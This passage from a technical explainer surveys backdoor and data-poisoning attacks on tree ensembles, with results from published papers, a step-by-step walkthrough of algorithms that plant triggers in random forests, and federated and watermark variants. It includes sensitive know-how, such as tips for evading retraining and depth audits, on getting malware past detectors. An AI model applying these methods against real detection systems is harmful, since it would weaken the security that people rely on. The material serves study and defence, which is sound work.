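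Their main target was LightGBM, a program for boosted trees. Boosting grows trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. It therefore lacks bagging's independent samples and equal votes, but its trees learn from the same shared training set. The model had 100 trees and learned from 600,000 Windows programs with 2,351 features each. The table gives the share of malware that escaped detection once it carried the trigger, counting only malware that an unpoisoned model caught:

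| Features in the trigger | 1,500 poisoned files (0.25%) | 3,000 (0.5%) | 6,000 (1%) | 12,000 (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.1% | 44.1% | 59.7% | 79.9% |
| 8 | 69.1% | 89.9% | 97.2% | 99.96% |
| 16 | 97.5% | 99.0% | 99.98% | 99.99% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 98.6 percent throughout. Doubling the trigger from 8 to 16 features helped the attacker more than quadrupling the number of poisoned files from 1,500 to 6,000.

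The attacker did not need to see the victim's model. Severi and colleagues used a neural network to design a 16-feature trigger, then used the trigger to poison the boosted trees. With 1 percent poison, the trees' accuracy on triggered malware fell by about 82 percent. Keeping the programs working was a bigger obstacle, because their tool could set only 17 features on arbitrary Windows programs. With a trigger made from these features, 1 percent poison let about 44 percent of the malware through.

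They also tried to find the poisoned files before training. An isolation forest, which looks for examples that are easy to separate from the rest, found all 6,000 poisoned files when they restricted it to the 32 most important features, but it also flagged about 11,500 harmless files. When it used all the features, it found only about 1 percent of the poisoned files. A stealthier attack copied combinations of values that already occurred together in benign files, and the restricted search then found 204 of the 6,000. However, that attack was much weaker under the 17-feature limit and let through only about 17 percent of the malware.

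The test closest to the port authority's situation used a random forest that classified PDF files. The dataset contained 10,000 files with 135 features each, and the attacker used the stealthier method with a 30-feature trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1.5 percent, the forest recognised on average only 21 percent of the triggered malware. At lower rates, results varied widely between runs. For the authority's 200,000 connections, 1.5 percent would be 3,000, or 15 percent of the connections the other ports supply. One busy port might be able to poison that many, but this test doesn't show whether network connections are as easy to poison as PDF files. Bachl and colleagues planted a backdoor in a random forest for intrusion detection, as "Pruning the trees and extracting the hidden rule" describes.

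### Boosted trees that resisted

*CatBack* tests XGBoost, another widely used program for boosted trees. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek optimised a trigger on a neural network, inserted it into rows of a table, changed their labels and trained XGBoost on the result. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, attack success ranged from about 94 to 100 percent across five datasets covering income, bank marketing, forest cover, card fraud and particle physics. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

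The attack also worked without CatBack's sophisticated trigger. At a 2 percent poisoning rate, a trigger of randomly chosen values, adapted from BadNets, succeeded 99.98 percent of the time against XGBoost on the income data, compared with 99.51 percent for CatBack. Tabdoor, an earlier attack on tabular data, succeeded only 18.6 percent of the time. It may have planted no backdoor at all, since 24 percent of the people in the data already belong to the target class and the paper's definition of success does not exclude them.

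Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) report a clearer case of resistance in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*. They attacked two LightGBM models, one that predicted the size of health insurance claims and one that detected fraudulent car insurance claims, by adding invented customers or claims to the training data. The triggers were particular combinations of ordinary values. One trigger for the health model was an accountant from York with heart disease.

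Adding one invented customer to the health model's training set of 11,123 rows roughly halved the predicted claim for that customer. A few more rows were enough to lower the predictions for other people who fitted the trigger. Random feature selection did not prevent this, although the model's settings limited each tree to about a third of the features.

The fraud model was much more resistant. Kühlem and colleagues added up to 1,000 rows to a training set of 12,335. When the rows were identical copies, the best of three triggers needed more than 200 copies to work. That trigger used a misspelt car make, "Mecedes", which occurred just three times in the original data. When the rows shared only the trigger, none of the three triggers worked on the boosted trees.

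The models' settings are part of the explanation. The fraud model required at least 170 training rows in every leaf, and each tree learned from about 36 percent of the rows. If 200 rows carried a trigger, a tree would receive about 72 of them, too few for a leaf of their own. With 1,000 rows it would receive about 360, yet the varied rows still failed, so leaf size cannot be the whole reason. The model also gave each fraudulent claim about 60 times the weight of a legitimate one, and all the poisoned rows were labelled legitimate. Kühlem and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on catching fraud made the attack harder.

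Reducing the health model's complexity by cutting the maximum number of leaves per tree from 41 to 10 made it more robust. Raising the fraud model's limit from 52 to 150 made no notable difference, but a version with up to 500 leaves per tree, a minimum of 20 rows per leaf and more trees was far easier to attack.

A random forest with scikit-learn's default settings is closer to the vulnerable end of this range, since it has no limit on the number of leaves and allows leaves with a single example. An owner could require larger leaves, though this would probably lower clean accuracy somewhat. Kühlem and colleagues did not test forests. The 400 stamped images in Khan and Abusaqer's smallest attack would have filled large leaves.

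### Neural ensembles trained on one poisoned set

Bagging on a poisoned training set produces members that all have the same backdoor. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025), which combines parts of several neural networks into one, lists models with identical backdoors among its challenging cases. Combining models helps most when the backdoors differ, because a part taken from one model may lack the backdoor of another.

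Agreement between members can also help a defender. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) proposes training several small networks of different designs on the suspect data and trying to extract a trigger from each. The defender treats a class as poisoned only if enough of the networks, for instance half, yield a trigger for it. This works because the poison affects most of the models trained on it, which is also why voting fails.

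Another approach makes the members unequal. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) trains two networks together on the same poisoned text data. One has limited capacity, so it tends to learn the trigger, which is easier to learn than the real task. Training combines the outputs of both networks, so the main network is less likely to learn the trigger too. A bagged forest has no such member, because all its trees are trained the same way and receive about the same share of poison.

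*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses a similar idea, adding a shortcut branch meant to learn the poisoned examples early in training. The paper also tests an attacker who knows about the branch and optimises the trigger to avoid it. In the attacker's own model, the trigger succeeded 99.84 percent of the time on the main branch and 55.59 percent on the shortcut. When the defender trained a new model on the poisoned data, the shortcut branch still learned the poisoned examples first, which suggests that the optimised trigger did not transfer well between training runs.

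## Poisoned data in individual bootstrap samples

An attacker who can add examples to one tree's bootstrap sample can tailor them to that tree. Huang and colleagues' black-box algorithm does this by finding the paths on which a triggered input would still receive a label other than the target and adding a training example for each path.

### Which paths a triggered input can take

A path through a tree is a list of conditions on features, and so is a backdoor rule. Huang and colleagues compare the two and sort the paths into three groups:

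- Some paths ignore the rule. They test none of the trigger's features.
- Some are compatible with it. They test at least one trigger feature, and a triggered input can meet all their conditions.
- Some are incompatible with it. They test at least one trigger feature, and no triggered input can meet all their conditions.

One condition that conflicts with the rule makes a path incompatible. Only ordinary inputs follow incompatible paths, so the attacker can leave those paths unchanged. Every triggered input follows a path that either ignores the rule or is compatible with it. If all of these paths end in the target label, the tree gives that label to every possible triggered input.

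A path that a triggered input could take but that ends in another label is called "unlearned". In the Iris tree from the first section, the trigger is a sepal width of 2.5 cm and a petal width of 0.7 cm, and the target label is versicolor. The eight paths sort as follows:

| Path | Relation to the rule | Label | Unlearned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores it (tests only petal length) | setosa | Yes |
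| 2 | Compatible (allows petal widths up to 1.65) | versicolor | No |
| 3 | Compatible (allows petal widths up to 1.55) | virginica | Yes |
| 4 to 8 | Incompatible (all require a petal width above 1.55) | various | No |

Path 7 also requires a sepal width of at most 3.1 cm, which a triggered flower satisfies, but its petals would be too narrow.

### Adding examples and rebuilding the tree

The algorithm then works in rounds:

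1. Build the tree from its bootstrap sample and list the unlearned paths.
2. For each unlearned path, pick at random one training example that follows it.
3. Copy that example, insert the trigger into the copy and give it the target label.
4. Add the copies to the sample and rebuild the tree.
5. Stop if no unlearned paths remain or the rounds have reached a preset limit. Otherwise return to step 2.

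Step 2 never comes up empty, because every leaf of a newly built tree holds at least one training example.

The copying in step 3 forces the tree to use the trigger. When the trigger consists of exact values, as here, the copy differs from the original only in the trigger's features, so both follow the same path until the tree tests one of those features. If the two have different labels, a fully grown tree must separate them, so it must test a trigger feature.

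In the first round on the Iris tree, the attacker needs one flower from path 1 and one from path 3. Two flowers from the Iris data would serve:

| Flower | Sepal width (cm) | Petal length (cm) | Petal width (cm) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original from path 1 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | setosa |
| Altered copy | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | versicolor |
| Original from path 3 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 1.4 | virginica |
| Altered copy | 2.5 | 5.6 | 0.7 | versicolor |

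The original tree separated setosa from the other species by petal length, with a threshold of 2.6 cm. That test no longer works perfectly, because the first copy has short petals and the label versicolor. Petal width still works, since no setosa in the data has petals wider than 0.6 cm and the copy's are 0.7 cm wide. The rebuilt tree that Huang and colleagues print does start from petal width, with a threshold of 0.65 cm, halfway between the two values. Its paths for narrower petals are:

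| Petal width (cm) | Petal length (cm) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.65 | any | setosa |
| above 0.65, up to 1.65 | up to 4.95 | versicolor |
| above 0.65, up to 1.05 | above 4.95 | versicolor |
| above 1.05, up to 1.55 | above 4.95 | virginica |

The other five paths match paths 4 to 8 of the original tree, except that they no longer require petals longer than 2.6 cm. The new threshold of 1.05 cm is halfway between the petal widths of the copies (0.7 cm) and the narrowest virginica (1.4 cm). Two added flowers could therefore account for the whole change.

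A triggered flower now takes the second or third path in this table, and both end in versicolor. The virginica with petals 5.5 cm long is now labelled versicolor, though the original tree still labelled it virginica after the attacker inserted the trigger.

The rebuilt tree follows a broader rule than the one the attacker wrote. It does not use sepal width, and it classifies any flower with petals between 0.65 and 1.05 cm wide as versicolor. This does not reduce accuracy on the Iris data, where the only flowers in that range are versicolors with petals 1.0 cm wide. On a dataset with more ordinary examples near the trigger, the broader rule could cause errors.

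### Why retraining gives no guarantee

The attacker chooses the examples but does not control which tests the learning procedure selects. Single trees are so unstable that each rebuild can rearrange the tree and create new unlearned paths.

An added example also represents only one of the many inputs that could carry the trigger. For example, the rebuilt tree might first divide the setosas by sepal length and put the altered copy in the branch for long sepals. The tree will test a trigger feature in that branch, but triggered flowers with short sepals go down the other branch, where they may still reach a setosa leaf. The next round adds an example there, but rebuilding the tree afterwards may change the first branch again.

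Limits on the tree's growth make the attacker's task harder. If the learning procedure stops splitting at a certain depth, the copy can end up in a mixed leaf where rows with the original label outnumber it. A minimum leaf size, such as the 170-row minimum in Kühlem and colleagues' fraud model, would have the same effect. The attacker would then have to add many copies over several rounds.

The attacker can at least tell whether the method has worked. If the list of unlearned paths is empty, the finished tree follows the rule for all triggered inputs. If the rounds run out first, the remaining paths show which triggered inputs will fail, and the attacker can choose another trigger before anyone deploys the forest.

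### From one tree to a majority

The attacker needs to alter only a bare majority of the n trees in a forest, which is ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 trees (for example, 51 out of 100). If the altered trees all give the target label to every triggered input, the others cannot outvote them.

With several labels, altering less than a majority of the trees may be enough. Suppose the attacker alters 45 trees out of 100. If a fifth of the other 55 misclassify a triggered digit and split their votes among the other wrong labels, only 44 trees vote for the correct label, and the target label wins by one vote. The attacker can't count on this for every image, so only altering a majority guarantees success.

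The argument depends on the forest counting votes. When a forest predicts a number by averaging the trees' outputs, Huang and colleagues say the attacker should alter all the trees. The guarantee is also weaker for a classifier that averages label shares, as scikit-learn's does, if the altered trees have mixed leaves.

### Splitting the rule between trees

Huang and colleagues allow each altered tree to contain only part of the rule, such as a condition on one trigger feature. An input that meets the whole rule also meets every part, so all the altered trees still vote for the target label.

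Take a forest of 100 trees for the Iris flowers. The attacker could divide the rule like this:

- 26 trees learn "if sepal width = 2.5, answer versicolor"
- 25 trees learn "if petal width = 0.7, answer versicolor"
- 49 trees stay as they are

A triggered flower meets both conditions and gets at least 51 votes for versicolor. An ordinary virginica with sepals 2.5 cm wide and petals 2.0 cm wide meets only the first condition. The 26 trees with that condition mislabel it, but the forest still classifies it correctly if at least 51 of the other 74 trees do.

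A partial rule would do more damage in a tree used alone. Eight flowers in the Iris data have sepals 2.5 cm wide, four of them versicolor and four virginica. Inserting the partial trigger doesn't change those virginicas, so the attacker's copies are identical to the originals except for their false label. The algorithm would keep adding such copies until the false label was the most common one at that leaf. The tree would then mislabel ordinary virginicas with sepals of that width.

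Even a tree with the complete rule can make this kind of mistake, as the broad petal-width range in the rebuilt Iris tree suggests. An ordinary input is at risk whenever the attacker has changed the label of the path it follows and that path either ignores the rule or is compatible with it. The altered trees can outvote the rest on their own only if all 51 make this mistake on the same input. Huang and colleagues consider that unlikely because the trees have different structures, but they do not guarantee that clean accuracy will be preserved.

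Their condition is also stricter than necessary, because the untouched trees make mistakes too. If ten of the 49 untouched trees already vote for the target label, 41 more votes from the altered trees are enough to change the result. The attack is therefore most likely to succeed on inputs where the forest already had a small vote margin.

### Results on six datasets

Huang and colleagues tested the method on random forests for six datasets. Besides Iris and MNIST, these cover breast tumours, RNA sequences (Cod-RNA), faults in electric motors (Sensorless) and malware infections of Windows computers (Microsoft Malware Prediction). For each dataset, they generated 20 rules by picking some features at random, a random value for each within its range in the training data, and a random target label. The figures are averages over the 20 rules:

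| Dataset | Training examples | Trees in the forest | Target label on triggered inputs, before | After | Examples added per tree | Clean accuracy, before and after | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 112 | 100 | 36.4% | 100% | 2.8 | 95.4%, 95.3% | 0.1 |
| Breast Cancer | 398 | 200 | 47.5% | 100% | 10.6 | 95.2%, 95.1% | 1.5 |
| Cod-RNA | 59,535 | 100 | 30.5% | 100% | 511 | 96.1%, 96.1% | 383 |
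| MNIST | 60,000 | 200 | 9.6% | 100% | 2,501 | 94.3%, 94.3% | 15,261 |
| Sensorless | 48,509 | 200 | 9.2% | 100% | 497 | 99.0%, 99.0% | 1,001 |
| Microsoft Malware | 49,000 | 300 | 56.2% | 100% | 1,622 | 71.0%, 71.0% | 1,289 |

The "before" column is well above zero because an unpoisoned forest already assigns the randomly chosen target label to many inputs, about half of them when there are only two labels.

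The amount of poison depends more on the shape of the trees than on the size of the dataset. Cod-RNA and MNIST have almost the same number of training examples, but the attacker had to add about five times as many examples for an MNIST tree. The trigger uses only a few of MNIST's 784 pixels, so it leaves most paths in a tree untouched, and about nine in ten leaves have a label other than the target. The MNIST trees averaged 2,401 unlearned paths, and the attacker added roughly one example for each. The ratio was somewhat higher on the smaller datasets, at up to 1.6 examples per unlearned path. The additions ranged from 0.9 percent of the training set on Cod-RNA to 4.2 percent on MNIST.

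The time required is only a modest obstacle for the attacker. The MNIST attack took a little over four hours on an ordinary PC, and the attacker could shorten that by working on several trees in parallel. Editing the trees directly took about an eighth as long.

Single trees with one rule also reached 100 percent success, but they lost slightly more clean accuracy than forests. On Iris, a single tree fell from 95.6 to 94.8 percent. The test set has only 38 flowers, so this is about six extra mistakes over all 20 runs, compared with about one for the forest. Better evidence comes from a larger comparison in which Huang and colleagues trained 500 single trees and 500 forests per dataset, with different random rules and training data. The change in clean accuracy varied much less for forests. Voting therefore helps this attacker by hiding the poison's side effects.

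### Several rules at once

The method becomes less reliable when the attacker plants several backdoors in the same forest. Huang and colleagues tried up to nine rules on two of the datasets:

| Number of rules | Sensorless: success | Sensorless: examples added per tree | Microsoft Malware: success | Microsoft Malware: examples added per tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 497 | 100% | 1,622 |
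| 3 | 98.5% | 1,408 | 100% | 5,593 |
| 5 | 92.2% | 2,344 | 100% | 10,050 |
| 7 | 92.1% | 3,435 | 99.9% | 14,965 |
| 9 | 88.9% | 4,783 | 99.8% | 19,875 |

Clean accuracy fell by about 0.1 percentage points on Sensorless and 0.6 on the malware data with nine rules. The nine-rule malware attack took more than 14 hours and added examples equal to about 40 percent of the training set.

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the method's reliance on data alone. Direct editing kept a success rate of 100 percent with all nine rules. The broad ranges that rebuilt trees learn may also contribute to the failures. If one rule spreads to neighbouring values, it can conflict with another rule that has a different target label. Such conflicts would be more common on Sensorless, which has 11 labels, than on the malware data, which has two. This weakness gives an owner little protection, though, because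 an attacker usually needs only one backdoor.

### Compared with poisoning the shared training set

Huang and colleagues do not compare their method with poisoning the shared training set, so this comparison is inferred from their figures and from how bootstrap sampling works. To put one poisoned example into 51 of 100 trees, this attacker must make 51 additions. A contributor to the shared training set would usually need only one, because an example added there reaches about 63 percent of the trees.

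In a forest of 200 trees, the attacker has to alter 101. At 2,501 examples for each MNIST tree, that comes to about 253,000 examples, more than four times the size of the original training set. Khan and Abusaqer, in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, got 100 percent success on MNIST with 400 stamped images in a shared training set of 8,000. The two experiments used different triggers, amounts of data and standards of success. Khan and Abusaqer only measured results on test images, while the black-box algorithm continues until the trigger works on every possible input. These differences make the exact ratio meaningless, but there is no sign that writing to individual samples saves effort.

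The attacker instead gains precision, because they can choose which trees to poison, see which decision paths the backdoor still fails on, and add examples only there. An audit of the shared training set would find nothing, because that set is unaltered.

The port authority's retraining check would still expose the attack, because at least 51 of the 101 trees would differ from the contractor's. A quicker check is to inspect the example count stored at each tree's root. In scikit-learn, the weighted count should normally equal the number of draws, so an MNIST tree with 2,501 extra examples would show 62,501 instead of 60,000. An attacker could evade this check by replacing examples instead of adding them, or by editing the stored count.

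### Federated forests

Few outsiders can write to individual bootstrap samples, but participants in federated learning have similar access. Several organisations train models on their own data and share the models, or updates to them, with a central server. In a federated forest, each participant grows trees from its own data, and the server pools the trees and counts their votes. A dishonest participant can poison only the data behind its own trees. Unlike the black-box attacker of Huang and colleagues, it can therefore poison the data behind a majority of the trees only if it supplies that majority.

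Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, simulated such a forest for intrusion detection with three participants, each contributing 100 trees. They used CICIDS2017, a public collection of benign and malicious network traffic, and gave each participant a different mixture of attack types. One participant reversed some of its labels at random:

| Labels reversed by the dishonest participant | Accuracy of its own 100 trees | Accuracy of all 300 trees |
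|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

The pooled forest hardly changed because 200 clean trees outvoted 100 poisoned ones. These figures come from a single run, and the dishonest participant's last figure is hard to explain. If that participant reversed 60 percent of the labels at random, the wrong label would be more common in most groups of similar connections, and its trees should have been wrong most of the time. The pooled result is still plausible, because 200 clean trees that agree would outvote the other 100 however those voted.

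The experiment did not include a trigger. With two labels and 300 trees, a participant whose 100 trees all responded to a trigger would need another 51 votes for a majority. The backdoor would work on any malicious connection that just over a quarter of the honest trees already mistook for benign. There would be few such connections, because the honest trees were accurate. The backdoor would be most likely to work on attack types that appeared mainly in the dishonest participant's data, since the other participants had fewer chances to learn them.

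Muallem and colleagues suggest that the server could identify a dishonest participant by testing every participant's trees on a common dataset. This test would have worked here when the participant reversed at least 40 percent of its labels. It would probably miss a backdoor, because trees with a well-made backdoor are as accurate on ordinary connections as trees from honest participants.

Pooling protects less well when the honest trees are weak. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) divided MNIST among 50 participants, a quarter of whom relabelled digits as the next digit up. The server collected trees from the participants over ten rounds. The attack reduced the accuracy of a federated random forest from 77.7 to 72.4 percent and of federated XGBoost from 85.3 to 79.8 percent. Even without an attack, the forest was far less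 accurate than the roughly 94 percent that ordinary forests reach on MNIST, so the vote would have been close on many images. The false labels for a given digit were also always the same wrong digit, which makes them harder to outvote than random ones.

An attack confined to the last 30 percent of the rounds did more harm, reducing the forest's accuracy to 65.7 percent and XGBoost's to 74.0 percent. This makes little sense in a plain vote, because the dishonest participants would have tainted only about 7.5 percent of the trees instead of 25 percent. Either the results are noisy or the later trees had more influence than the earlier ones. Mapakshi and colleagues also tried rejecting participants whose models had unusual error rates, but this raised the forest's accuracy under the full-length attack only from 72.4 to 73.9 percent. This filter, too, relies on signs that a backdoor is designed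 to avoid.

Boosted trees have no majority of independent votes for an attacker to capture. Huang and colleagues say that an attacker could also add triggered examples step by step while XGBoost trains, but they tested only random forests. *FederBoost* (2020), which presents a system for training boosted trees across several organisations, acknowledges that a participant could plant a backdoor by poisoning its local data. The participant could also make the backdoor harder to detect by falsifying its gradients, the numbers that the learning procedure uses to correct the current errors. The paper leaves preventing both attacks to future work.

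## Control of the learning procedure or of the finished trees

The white-box algorithm of Huang and colleagues plants a backdoor by writing tests for the trigger directly into the finished trees.

### Inserting a leaf for triggered inputs

The algorithm starts from the unlearned paths, the ones that a triggered input can take but that end in a label other than the target. It converts them by expanding a node, which means placing two new tests above it. Suppose feature f has the value b in the trigger, and ε is a small number. An input that used to go straight to the node now meets these conditions:

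- If f is at most b − ε, the input continues to the node as before.
- If f is above b − ε and at most b + ε, the input goes to a new leaf with the target label.
- If f is above b + ε, the input continues to the node as before.

In the Iris tree, the unlearned paths are 1 and 3. If the attacker uses petal width, which is 0.7 cm in the trigger, for both expansions and sets ε to 0.01 cm, those two paths become six:

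| Replaces | Petal length (cm) | Petal width (cm) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | up to 2.6 | up to 0.69 | setosa |
| Path 1 | up to 2.6 | above 0.69, up to 0.71 | versicolor (new leaf) |
| Path 1 | up to 2.6 | above 0.71 | setosa |
| Path 3 | above 4.95 | up to 0.69 | virginica |
| Path 3 | above 4.95 | above 0.69, up to 0.71 | versicolor (new leaf) |
| Path 3 | above 4.95 | above 0.71, up to 1.55 | virginica |

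The other six paths of the original tree stay the same. A flower with the trigger ends in a versicolor leaf whatever its petal length. The edit is also much narrower than the black-box method's change, which caused every flower with petals between 0.65 and 1.05 cm wide to be classified as versicolor.

Each expansion tests only one of the trigger's features, which the algorithm picks at random. If it had picked sepal width for path 1, the new leaf would catch every short-petalled flower with sepals 2.5 cm wide, whether or not its petals matched the trigger. That does no harm on the Iris data, where no setosa has sepals of that width, but it would do a lot of harm if the chosen feature had only a few possible values. If half of all network connections use a certain protocol, an expansion that tests only the protocol could send half of the ordinary traffic that reaches it to the new leaf. A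 careful attacker could nest several expansions so that an input has to match the whole trigger, but this would make the tree deeper.

### Which nodes the attacker can expand

For each unlearned path, the algorithm starts at the leaf and moves up towards the root, collecting nodes that meet two conditions:

- Every path through the node is unlearned.
- The tests below the node leave at least one trigger feature unused.

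It stops at the first node that fails either condition, then picks one of the collected nodes at random and expands it with an unused trigger feature.

The conditions prevent contradictory tests. Paths 3 and 5 of the Iris tree share a node that tests whether the petal width is at most 1.55 cm. If the attacker inserted the petal-width tests above that node, flowers with petals narrower than 0.69 cm would reach it, but none could take the branch for petals wider than 1.55 cm. This dead branch would not change any prediction, but it would look odd to an inspector. Path 5 is incompatible with the trigger, so the shared node fails the first condition. The parent of path 1's leaf is the root, which also fails, so the attacker has to make both Iris expansions at the leaves.

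In larger trees the algorithm can often choose a higher node. This helps the attacker because one expansion converts all the unlearned paths below that node, and the change is harder to remove by pruning, for the reasons given in "Pruning the trees and extracting the hidden rule".

The algorithm always succeeds because the leaf of an unlearned path meets both conditions, since only one path goes through it and there are no tests below it. After each expansion, the algorithm crosses every path through the expanded node off its list. It cannot later expand a node above or below that one, because some path through such a node would no longer be on the list. Each rule therefore adds at most two tests to any original path and at most two levels to the tree's depth.

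### Results beside the black-box method

Huang and colleagues tested the white-box method on the same six datasets, and it also reached 100 percent success on triggered test inputs. The table shows how much work each method needed:

| Dataset | Unlearned paths per tree | White-box: changes per tree | Black-box: examples added per tree | White-box: seconds | Black-box: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
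| Iris | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Breast Cancer | 6.6 | 2.9 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Cod-RNA | 390 | 3.6 | 511 | 49 | 383 |
| MNIST | 2,401 | 3.2 | 2,501 | 1,831 | 15,261 |
| Sensorless | 372 | 2.7 | 497 | 173 | 1,001 |
| Microsoft Malware | 1,622 | 3.4 | 1,622 | 489 | 1,289 |

Clean accuracy after the white-box attack matched the original forest's to a tenth of a percentage point on every dataset.

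The figure of 3.4 changes is surprisingly low. The malware data has only two labels, and the last split above a pair of leaves usually separates them, so one leaf of each pair already has the target label. Almost every node above a leaf should then fail the first condition, and the attacker would need hundreds of changes. The program that produced these figures probably expands nodes higher in the tree than the published conditions allow. The backdoor would still work, because the new leaf intercepts every triggered input that reaches the expanded node.

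Planting several rules weakened the black-box attack but not the white-box attack, whose success rate stayed at 100 percent even with nine rules. Planting all nine required only 27 or 28 changes per tree. However, the white-box method lost most of its speed advantage, taking 12.7 hours to plant nine rules on the malware data, compared with 14.6 hours for the black-box method.

Extra depth can reveal the attack. In a separate test on single trees, those trained on four of the six datasets had 20 levels, and the white-box method increased their depth to 22. The black-box method left it at 20 because the learning procedure enforces the depth limit. An owner who knows that the trees should have at most 20 levels could find the edited ones by measuring their depth. Nine rules could add as many as 18 levels. An attacker could avoid this check by expanding only short paths where possible, or by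 nesting fewer tests.

Wider ranges reduce accuracy more. Huang and colleagues also used the method for a harmless purpose, making a forest give the same label to every input within a set distance of a known example. This worked perfectly for the examples they tested, but accuracy on the malware data fell from 71.0 to 69.4 percent, probably because a wide range on a single feature covers more ordinary inputs.

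### Ensembles that average or add scores

Huang and colleagues say the white-box algorithm applies easily to other tree ensembles because it works on individual trees, but their experiments cover only random forests that combine their trees' outputs by voting. Inserting a leaf works in any decision tree, but the number of trees an attacker has to change depends on how the ensemble combines their outputs.

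Altering a majority of the trees is still enough in a classification forest that averages label shares, as scikit-learn's does. The attacker writes the new leaves and can give the target label a share of 100 percent in each. If the attacker does this in 51 of 101 trees, the target label's average share is at least about 50.5 percent, so the forest predicts that label.

A regression forest predicts a number by averaging the trees' predictions. Suppose 100 trees each predict an insurance claim of 1,000 euros, and the attacker wants the forest to predict 0. Changing 51 trees to predict 0 lowers the average only to 490 euros. Huang and colleagues therefore say that the attacker has to change all the trees.

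That is true if every new leaf contains the target value, but a white-box attacker can write any number into a leaf. In this example, 51 trees that predict about −961 would bring the average to 0, and so would a single tree that predicts −99,000. The attacker cannot hit an exact target this way for every input, because the untouched trees' predictions vary, but someone who only wants a very low prediction does not need to be exact. Trees that predict negative insurance claims would be easy to spot, so changing every tree is also stealthier.

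Boosted trees add up scores. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, by Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025), gives the usual formula. If Fₖ is the total score for label k over all rounds of boosting, the model's probability for that label is:

pₖ = e^(Fₖ) / (sum of e^(Fₛ) over all labels s)

The attack succeeds here if the attacker can add enough to the target label's score to overtake the others. Suppose a malicious connection scores 3 for "attack" and −3 for "benign", which gives "attack" a probability of 99.8 percent. A new leaf that adds 10 to the "benign" score in one tree raises that score to 7, and the model then classifies the connection as benign with a probability of 98.2 percent. An attacker worried about inspection could spread the 10 points over 100 trees, adding 0.1 in each.

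The formula therefore suggests that a boosted ensemble could be easier to edit than a voting forest, where each tree has only one vote.

### Adding and removing a backdoor by updating the model

Boosted trees are harder to change by retraining, because a change to one tree affects what all later trees should have learned. The method of Lin and colleagues instead updates a finished model in place when someone adds or deletes training examples. It goes through the trees in order and re-evaluates the split at each node on the new data. Under the recommended setting, it keeps a split that is still among the best tenth of the candidates, and otherwise regrows the part of the tree below that node. It then corrects the scores at the leaves, leaving the number of trees unchanged.

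To check that updates really add and remove what a model has learned, they planted a backdoor and took it out again. They trained a model on clean data, updated it with examples that carried a trigger, and then deleted those examples:

| Dataset | Attack success, clean model | After adding the poisoned examples | After deleting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optdigits | 8.9% | 100% | 9.7% |
| Pendigits | 4.0% | 100% | 5.6% |
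| Letter | 1.4% | 100% | 3.5% |
| Covtype | 47.8% | 100% | 51.7% |

Clean accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the original model's. The starting value for Covtype, a forest-cover dataset, is probably high because the target label is common in the data.

The experiment shows that an attacker who can submit updates could add a backdoor after the owner has first trained and tested the model, without access to the trees. Adding 5,500 examples to a model trained on 5.5 million took 27 seconds, compared with 177 seconds for the original training.

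Deletion is useful to a defender only after someone has identified exactly which examples are poisoned. Success rates after deletion were 0.8 to 3.9 points higher than the clean model's on all four datasets, so the updates may leave a trace of the backdoor. Lin and colleagues mention that similar deletion methods already exist for random forests.

### Watermarks in tree ensembles

The owner of a model can use some of the same techniques to prove ownership. A watermark is identifying information hidden in a model's behaviour so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy. *Watermarking Decision Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark for random forests trained without bootstrap sampling.

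The owner picks a secret string of zeros and ones, one per tree, and a secret set of training examples. Every tree with a 0 must classify all the secret examples correctly, and every tree with a 1 must misclassify them all. The owner trains two forests, one with the true labels on the secret examples and one with reversed labels. If any tree doesn't classify the secret examples as required, the owner increases the weight of those examples and trains again. The final forest takes each tree from one forest or the other, according to the string. To check a suspected copy, a court would look at how each tree classifies the secret examples.

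With 2 percent of the training data in the secret set and half the digits set to 1, accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points on three datasets. A trainer who controls the weights can therefore dictate how half the trees behave on hundreds of chosen inputs while losing little accuracy. The secret examples share no pattern that someone could insert into new inputs, so this isn't a backdoor. But a dishonest trainer could apply the same reweighting to examples with a trigger.

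Trees that have to make mistakes tend to grow larger, so the owner limits their depth and number of leaves to hide the watermark. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues tested this by guessing each tree's digit from its depth. They called the guesses ineffective because they could not recover the whole string, but depth still revealed part of it on two of the three datasets. The guesses were right for 46 of 70 trees on the breast-cancer data and 57 of 90 on a two-digit version of MNIST, both clearly better than chance. On the third dataset, exactly half were right.

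The scheme assumes that the thief does not modify the stolen forest. *Robust Watermarking on Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (2025) studies watermarking for boosted trees.

### Backdoors hidden in random numbers

An outsourced trainer might use the right data and algorithm and still plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is possible for a kind of classifier that learns from random features. They also proved that nobody can detect the backdoor in a reasonable time if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

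The classifier computes m random features of an input x and adds them up with weights:

h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ are random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The dot product gᵢ · x is the sum of the products of matching elements of gᵢ and x. The predicted label is the sign of h(x).

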